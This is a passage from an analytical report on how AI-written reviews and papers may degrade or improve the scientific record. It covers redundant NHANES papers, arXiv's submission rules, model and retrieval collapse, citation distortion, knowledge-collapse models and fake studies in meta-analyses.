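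In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers then reported finding 411 redundant papers. Papers counted as redundant if they linked the same factor to the same condition in the same population, with at most minor differences such as the years covered. Six papers in one year tested whether the same score for diet and lifestyle is linked to chronic kidney disease.

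| Year | Single-factor papers (Suchak) | Redundant papers (Maupin) | All papers using NHANES (Maupin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 4 (average for 2014–2021) | 3 | 1,944 |
| 2022 | 33 | 12 | 2,535 |
| 2024 | 190 (to October 9) | 198 | 5,182 |

The number of NHANES papers doubled between 2022 and 2024. By the earlier calculation, that would roughly quadruple the number of coincidental duplicates. The number of duplicates actually rose about 17-fold, so coincidence can't explain most of the increase unless authors' topics also became much more concentrated.

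Whether LLMs caused the rise is less clear, because neither team measured whether the authors had used them. The number of single-factor papers jumped from about 4 a year to 33 in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Paper mills and ready-made software for analysing NHANES could both have started the trend. LLMs may have accelerated it later by making papers easier to write.

Reviewers also have to deal with these papers, which aren't reviews themselves. Suchak and colleagues looked at 28 published links between single factors and depression. Researchers who test many factors will find some links by chance, so the team applied a standard correction for testing all 28. Only 13 links remained statistically significant. The vitamin D link lost significance when its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link, rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

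Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers reporting that vitamin D levels are linked to depression. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappears after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the better analysis. A reviewer who relied on the number of studies or citations would reach the wrong conclusion. Several AI systems could make the same mistake because they favour highly cited papers.

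### New rules for submissions

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring reviews and position papers (which argue for an opinion) to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. arXiv announced the rule in *Attention Authors*. The news site 404 Media reports that the section was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and that arXiv called many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to arXiv, the rule mainly enforces an old policy. arXiv had never routinely accepted reviews, but its moderators had let in some that were of academic interest and came from known researchers.

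arXiv cited AI-written text as a reason but published no figures on it. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, therefore compared reviews with other computer science papers, using two detection methods. LLM-generated text had increased in both groups and was more common in reviews. However, there were almost six times as many LLM-generated papers among the non-reviews, simply because most papers aren't reviews. For example, suppose 15% of 1,000 reviews and 10% of 9,000 other papers are LLM-generated. The reviews have the higher rate, but they account for 150 of the LLM-generated papers and the others for 900.

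The rule can thus reduce the number of unnecessary surveys on arXiv, but it can't do much about AI-written papers in general. It also affects some fields much more than others, and Antoniak found that arXiv's Computers and Society category could lose half of its papers. Peer review isn't a reliable filter, since it missed most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues traced from preprints to journals.

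#### Bans and caps

In May 2026, arXiv acted against authors who don't check what an LLM has written. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives examples such as references that don't exist, dummy figures where the real data should be, and remarks by the chatbot that the authors forgot to delete. Once the ban ends, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them.

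Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban also covers only carelessness that leaves obvious traces. Someone who deletes the chatbot's comments and checks that every reference exists can still post an unnecessary survey.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv went further and capped submissions in every field. Each person can make at most two submissions a month and have no more than three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026). Boboris, writing for arXiv, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier. The rule on reviews had been in force for most of a year by then, but it could hardly have prevented this growth, because even 900 reviews a month would be only about 2% of September's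 total.

#### Effects on early-career authors

These rules may be hardest on people early in their careers. A doctoral student who reads widely for a thesis can turn that reading into a survey before having any results to publish. arXiv's rule makes the student wait for peer review, which can take months, and a survey of a fast-moving topic may be out of date by then. Lin and colleagues point out that computer science conferences typically don't accept surveys, so the student may have few places to send one. The delay matters less for established researchers because their colleagues already know their work.

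The old practice was hardly fairer, because it made exceptions for known researchers. The new rule at least applies one standard to everyone. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. If journals do this, requiring peer review would again favor known researchers.

The cap on submissions is probably less of a problem for most students, who rarely have more than two papers ready in a month. It mainly affects prolific authors and anyone who uploads papers for a large group. Avasthi argues more broadly that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators have, even though researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Her complaint is reasonable for original research but less convincing for surveys, because readers' time is limited too, and a tenth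 survey of the same papers takes up more of it without giving them new results.

None of these sources measures how the rules have affected authors at different career stages. Comparing who posted surveys on arXiv before and after October 2025 would be a good start.

### Surveys that a community keeps up to date

Lin and colleagues also propose replacing many separate surveys with one that researchers maintain together, which they call a Dynamic Live Survey. Someone sets up a page that lays out a topic's scope, main questions and founding papers. An AI agent then monitors new papers and benchmark results, adds short summaries within hours and flags emerging trends. Experts revise the categories, resolve conflicting interpretations and write critical comparisons.

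The system would record every change and who made it, as programmers do with code. Experts who disagree about how to organise the field could develop alternative versions and merge them into the main one after review and a vote. Every few months, the system would save a fixed copy that other authors can cite. Contributors would get formal credit, for example as co-authors of these copies.

This division of labour fits the evidence. AI systems are good at finding and describing recent papers, but human surveys still scored higher on comparison and critical analysis in DeepSurvey-Bench. One maintained survey would also spare readers from choosing among five similar ones, and its authors could correct a mistake without publishing a new paper.

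However, experts would have to check summaries as fast as the agent adds them. arXiv's AI-related categories receive 1,377 papers a week, so a survey of a topic that attracts 1% of them would gain about 14 summaries a week, and readers would see each one before an expert had checked it. LLMs often overstate findings when they summarise papers, so a survey that updates within hours could spread an error faster than a conventional one. Lin and colleagues could avoid this by having the agent hold each summary until someone approves it, though the survey would then update more slowly.

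A single survey also has more influence over how people understand a field. Lahlou's team got two politically different reviews from two lists of papers, and a reader could at least have compared them. If a community votes on one main version, the majority's view may become the only one that most people read. Branches would preserve the alternatives, but readers would have to look for them.

The hardest problem may be persuading people to contribute. Ioannidis found that researchers produced redundant reviews partly because each one counted as a publication. Writing a separate survey as first author still helps most careers more than making fifty edits to a shared page. Lin and colleagues' offer of co-authorship would help only if universities and funders valued it when deciding whom to hire or fund. Lin and colleagues describe their proposal as experimental and report no trial of it.

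## Theories of how automated writing changes shared knowledge

Audits and publication counts can measure what has already entered the scientific record, but not whether errors and repetition will fade or build up as later authors and AI models learn from earlier texts. Researchers have several theories about this, but have tested them mostly in simulations, on small models, or on literature that predates LLMs. The theories describe different kinds of damage, so a good rebuttal of one may not apply to another.

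### Models trained on their own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when a model learns from text generated by an earlier model. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) summarises the two stages they described, in which the model first loses rare content and may later settle on a narrow range of output unlike the original data. The paper also reproduces their best-known example, which starts with a small language model given a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued writing about architecture. After nine rounds of training on earlier models' output, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

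The simplest case involves no language at all. Take a bell curve, draw $n$ values from it, fit a new bell curve to those values, throw the old curve away and repeat. The values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the standard fitting method underestimates the variance, a measure of spread, by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

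$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs keep much more and raise the average.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so rare words tend to disappear first. If ideas behaved like words, a finding mentioned five times would disappear about 20 times as fast as one mentioned 100 times.

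#### What happens if the original data remain

The calculation above assumes that each generation's output replaces everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this assumption by training series of small language models on short children's stories. Error rose with each round when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to the old ones.

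They also proved why this happens in a simpler type of model. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If developers keep the old data and add to it, the bound on the error added in round $i$ is $1/i^2$ as large. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, the total error is at most about 1.64 times what a single round adds under replacement. If developers discard the old data but generate a larger set each time, error still grows without limit, though slowly.

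Rare content can disappear even when total error stays within a limit. In the same study, models generating pictures of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and they apparently stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) covers the more realistic case in which developers can't tell human text from AI text. It returns to the bell curve but keeps all earlier data and mixes new real values with generated ones. If the process starts with 100 real values, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however much generated data arrives later. Any fixed share of real data in each new batch eventually brings the estimate back to the true curve. But recovery slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and it can become arbitrarily slow as that share rises.

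AI-written reviews are therefore unlikely to damage science through model collapse in its strict form, because archives keep the original papers and researchers keep publishing new data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 critique by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions.

### Search tools that retrieve AI text

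Programs that write reviews could have a similar problem without retraining, because they retrieve documents as they work. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked a model a question ten times, turned some of its answers into web articles, added those to its sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In a control without these articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

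One question asked for the best current streamers on Twitch, a video platform. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After the team replaced sources one at a time for five rounds, every name appeared in either all the answers or none. When they repeated the experiment, different names survived, so survival wasn't a sign of merit. A single article based on the model's own answer could start this narrowing. Models cited such articles more than others even after the team controlled for quality.

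The simulations exaggerate the danger for science because they add no new human articles during a run, and many of their questions, like the one about streamers, have no correct answer. Druck and Smith also work for a marketing firm, whose clients care about which names chatbots mention. A review program that draws its claims from original studies would avoid most of the problem, but it could still arise in the choice of categories. SurveyWeave, for example, uses earlier surveys to plan its outline. If AI systems wrote those surveys, the program may treat one system's arbitrary arrangement as the accepted way to divide the field.

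### Reviews that make the same mistakes

Several reviews of one question are useful partly because their authors make different mistakes. Suppose ten reviews each estimate how much text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and a reader averages the ten figures. If every estimate has the same error variance, and the errors of any two reviews have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ reviews are worth only

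$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation, ten reviews are worth ten. With $\rho = 0.65$, they are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.65), or about 1.5. Adding more reviews barely helps, because the value can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.5.

The 0.65 is illustrative, not measured. It is similar to the share of references that Lin and colleagues found recent surveys had in common, but two reviews can cite the same papers and misread different ones. Reviews by people aren't independent either, because they often include the same studies.

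Greater accuracy can also make up for lost independence. Suppose errors in human reviews correlate at 0.3, so that ten reviews are as informative as 2.7 independent ones. The average of ten AI reviews with a correlation of 0.65 would be equally accurate if their error variance were about 54% of that of the human reviews. But readers who counted ten agreeing reviews as ten separate confirmations would still be misled.

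*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models how independence could erode over time. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and repeatedly averages their belief with those of acquaintances. An AI system learns from people's current beliefs and returns a summary, which they also take into account. If the system updates quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has already influenced. In the model, beyond a certain updating speed, no choice of training data reliably improves people's learning across a range of social networks.

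In the model, slower updating and separate systems for separate topics each make reliable improvement possible. Replacing the specialised systems with one general system worsens learning on at least one topic. This supports having specialists run review tools for their own fields. However, nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start, whereas scientists continually run experiments that could correct a shared mistake.

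### How citations turn a weak claim into a fact

The best evidence that reviews can distort a field predates LLMs. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, accumulates in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them.

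Ten of the papers contained the key experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Authors mostly ignored the critical results and rarely argued against them.

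Review articles concentrated this attention. Greenberg counted every chain of citations leading from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, the three chains are A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Of about 220,000 chains that supported the claim, 63% passed through a single review, and 95% passed through at least one of four reviews by the same research group, none of which contained new data.

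Later papers also stated claims with more certainty than the papers they cited. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that they come before other damage. In another case, authors cited a study as confirmation although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

Greenberg measured the effect of selective citation by simulating a literature in which every paper that supported the claim also cited the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones. Authors could therefore have prevented most of the distortion by citing the critical papers, without any new experiment.

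#### A claim can spread this way and still be roughly right

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, found the same pattern in a larger literature. They collected 3,693 documents that state or are cited for at least one of two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. About 80% of the citation chains for the first figure, and 60% for the second, ended in documents that had no data or didn't contain the number.

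Puy and colleagues recalculated the figures from available data and found plausible ranges of 18–50% for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45–90% for water. Both familiar numbers lie within these ranges, so their main fault is false precision. In about 9% of the citation chains, a hedged claim became a firm one, and in about 8% the reverse happened, so authors don't always exaggerate.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar citation network around an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. In the studies it analysed, an article questioning the operation was cited only twice. These cases show that citation can create false authority, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose claims they had reason to examine.

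LLMs could speed up each step. They favour highly cited papers, often drop words such as "may", and can copy an error that several sources share, as one tool did with the definition of the Spanish plume. Lin and colleagues also worry that AI-written surveys will start citing one another, which would raise the standing of weak papers while readers overlook better ones. None of these sources documents a false scientific belief that spread mainly through AI-written reviews.

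### Too many papers for new ideas to get noticed

A large number of papers may slow a field down, even if every paper is accurate. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) proposes two reasons. Readers with too much to read tend to judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, so an idea that doesn't fit them is less likely to be published or cited. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too fast, none has time to build a following.

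Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later authors who cite it tend not to cite the older work it builds on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
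| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | under 1 year |

Very few papers in large fields ever become famous, and those that do become famous almost immediately. A paper whose value people would recognise only gradually has much less chance of becoming famous, so the last row is less encouraging than it may look.

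Large fields are often older, and a mature field may have fewer surprises left and an established set of classic papers. Chu and Evans found that field size still mattered after they accounted for time, but they say they can't rule out other causes. Their data predate ChatGPT and cover papers in general, not only reviews.

Reviews could reduce crowding or make it worse. A good review saves people from reading hundreds of papers and can direct them to a neglected one. An AI-written review that selects papers by citation count would instead direct them to papers that are already widely cited, and readers without time to read the original papers would be especially dependent on its selection.

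### When people rely on summaries

Peterson's theory of knowledge collapse is about people rather than models. He defines the collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. A rare book may still be in the library, but it has no effect if everyone assumes a two-paragraph summary covers the subject.

In Peterson's simulation, a bell-shaped curve with wide tails represents the truth. In each round, 25 people decide whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle of it, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the latest 100 samples. Peterson measures its distance from the truth on a scale where 0 means the two curves are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

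When AI samples cost the same as full ones, the distance from the truth was 0.09. When they were 20% cheaper, it rose to 0.22, which Peterson describes as 2.3 times as far, and at half price it was 0.40. In these runs, each new generation took existing public knowledge as the full range of what there was to know. Without this generational turnover, the tails still shrank, but the loss didn't keep getting worse.

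These numbers depend on the harsh assumption that the simulated AI ignores everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is almost half of the curve. When Peterson let it cover two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The simulated people also resisted collapse if they quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable. The model is therefore useful for deciding what to measure (how much AI summaries leave out and how soon readers notice), but it isn't a forecast of how much knowledge science will lose.

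#### Losing what people learn along the way

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that when people put effort into their own problems, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a researcher who reads 60 papers to design an experiment may notice that two of them contradict each other and tell her colleagues. If an AI system recommends a design instead, she gets what she needs, but nobody hears about the contradiction.

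Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one equation:

$$G' = (1-\delta)G + \lambda e$$

Here $G$ is the stock of shared knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, $G'$ is next year's stock, $\delta$ is the share that becomes outdated or forgotten each year, $e$ is people's average effort, and $\lambda$ is how much each unit of effort adds. The stock stops changing when $G = \lambda e / \delta$. If a tenth of the stock is lost each year and people add 0.08, it settles at 0.8. If AI advice then leads people to halve their effort, it settles at 0.4. It may fall further, because in the full model people gain less from studying a problem when they share less background knowledge, so they reduce their effort again.

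In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, very accurate AI advice can eventually reduce shared knowledge to zero if it makes people put much less effort into learning for themselves, even though each person benefits at first. Moderately accurate advice can be better for society than highly accurate advice. In the same model, better pooling of what people have learned always helps. Literature reviews pool knowledge, so the model also supports the hope that AI-written reviews could do good.

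Kallel and El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. They also point out that people may spend the time they save on other work that adds to shared knowledge. The best-known evidence is from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may be working out the same problems in private chats, in which case the knowledge would exist but other people wouldn't have access to it.

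The model also leaves out some of the ways people maintain knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that its generations never overlap, whereas in science older researchers train younger ones and remember what went wrong before. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which people can copy an AI system or learn for themselves. In this model, copying saves effort but leaves the group better off only if people learn for themselves when a copied answer fails, which requires them to recognise the failure. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats this ability to check AI output as a public good, which each person has too little reason to maintain.

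### Fake studies in real reviews

An honest, careful reviewer can still reach a false conclusion if some of the studies are fake. Reynolds, of the University of Cambridge, and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2025 that AI-generated papers present "an existential crisis" for evidence synthesis. The Conservation Research Institute's summary of the article says that reviewers already unknowingly cite retracted papers in systematic reviews, and that most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after someone notifies their authors. It also says that in March 2025 an AI program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI produced a manuscript, including the experiments, that passed peer review for a workshop.

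A fake trial can greatly change a combined result because its author chooses how precise it looks. In the example of two reminder trials at the start of this report, the combined effect was a cut of 8.8 percentage points in missed appointments. An invented trial that reported a cut of 20 points with a standard error of 2 would receive the same weight as the more precise of the real trials. Including it would raise the combined effect to 13.8 points, and a check of the references would find nothing wrong.

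Reynolds and colleagues propose a network of continually updated evidence databases, each covering a broad subject, with people overseeing the AI that helps maintain them. When a journal retracts a study, the database would remove it and recalculate every result that depended on it, so reviews would not stay wrong after a retraction. The database can't remove a fake study that nobody has detected, although a program that compares thousands of trials might detect implausible data that a reader of one paper would miss. Different institutions would host the databases, which should also make it less likely that one mistake affects everyone.

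Reynolds and colleagues' worry is reasonable, but these accounts include no estimate of how many AI-generated studies have entered systematic reviews or how many conclusions those studies have changed.

### How AI could improve the record

The low cost and speed that make AI reviews worrying also make it possible to check work that people have never had time to check. Puy and colleagues had to trace thousands of documents to test two numbers. An AI system that reads full texts could do this for many of the claims that scientists repeat in their introductions, and report which citation chains end without data. It could also search for neglected studies that contradict those claims, since omitting such studies caused most of the damage in Greenberg's case.

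Existing programs can already look up references, flag retractions and compare claims with the full text of the cited papers. If such tools checked old reviews as well as new ones, they could make the scientific record more reliable than it was before LLMs.

A checker may share the writer's mistakes, which limits how many errors it catches. Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its claims wrong and a checker catches 80% of those errors, leaving 1% of claims wrong. Now suppose the checker runs on the same model and always misses half of the errors, because the model misreads those passages in the same way each time. If it catches 80% of the other half, 3% of claims are still wrong: 2.5% from the half it always misses and 0.5% from the rest. Using a different model or a person for the check should help.

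The greater obstacle is getting errors corrected once they are found. In the Lancet audit, publishers had yet to act on nearly all of the papers with fabricated references. AI can produce a list of suspect claims overnight, but an editor still has to contact the authors, hear their defence and decide. Unless journals simplify corrections or devote more resources to them, better detection may mostly add to the number of suspect claims awaiting a decision.

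### Telling the two outcomes apart

The number of reviews and the amount of AI text in them would rise in either case, so neither can settle the question. The following measurements would be more informative.

| What to measure | If AI is degrading the record | If AI is improving it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in separate reviews of the same question | Reviews increasingly share the same errors | Errors become rarer and no more alike |
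| Citation chains behind common claims | More of them end without data | More of them lead to data, including contrary results |
| Reviews that include a study after its retraction | They stay uncorrected as long as before, or longer | Authors or databases correct them within weeks |
| Citations in fields where many authors use AI | They concentrate further on the same famous papers | Neglected and new papers receive a larger share |
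| Time that researchers save by reading less | They contribute less to public discussion and correction | They spend it on new data, replications or corrections |

The last row is the most direct test of the knowledge-collapse model. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically put the time they save into work that adds to shared knowledge. A test would have to follow the same people across public sites, private tools and publications, since a decline in activity on one site may only mean they have moved elsewhere.

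Most of these comparisons also need a baseline from before 2022, scored with the same method, because human authors were spreading errors and favouring famous papers long before LLMs. Even then, fields that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways, so an experiment would give clearer evidence. For example, a journal could randomly select half of the reviews it receives, have an AI system check every citation in them before publication, and ask experts a year later to count the errors in each group.
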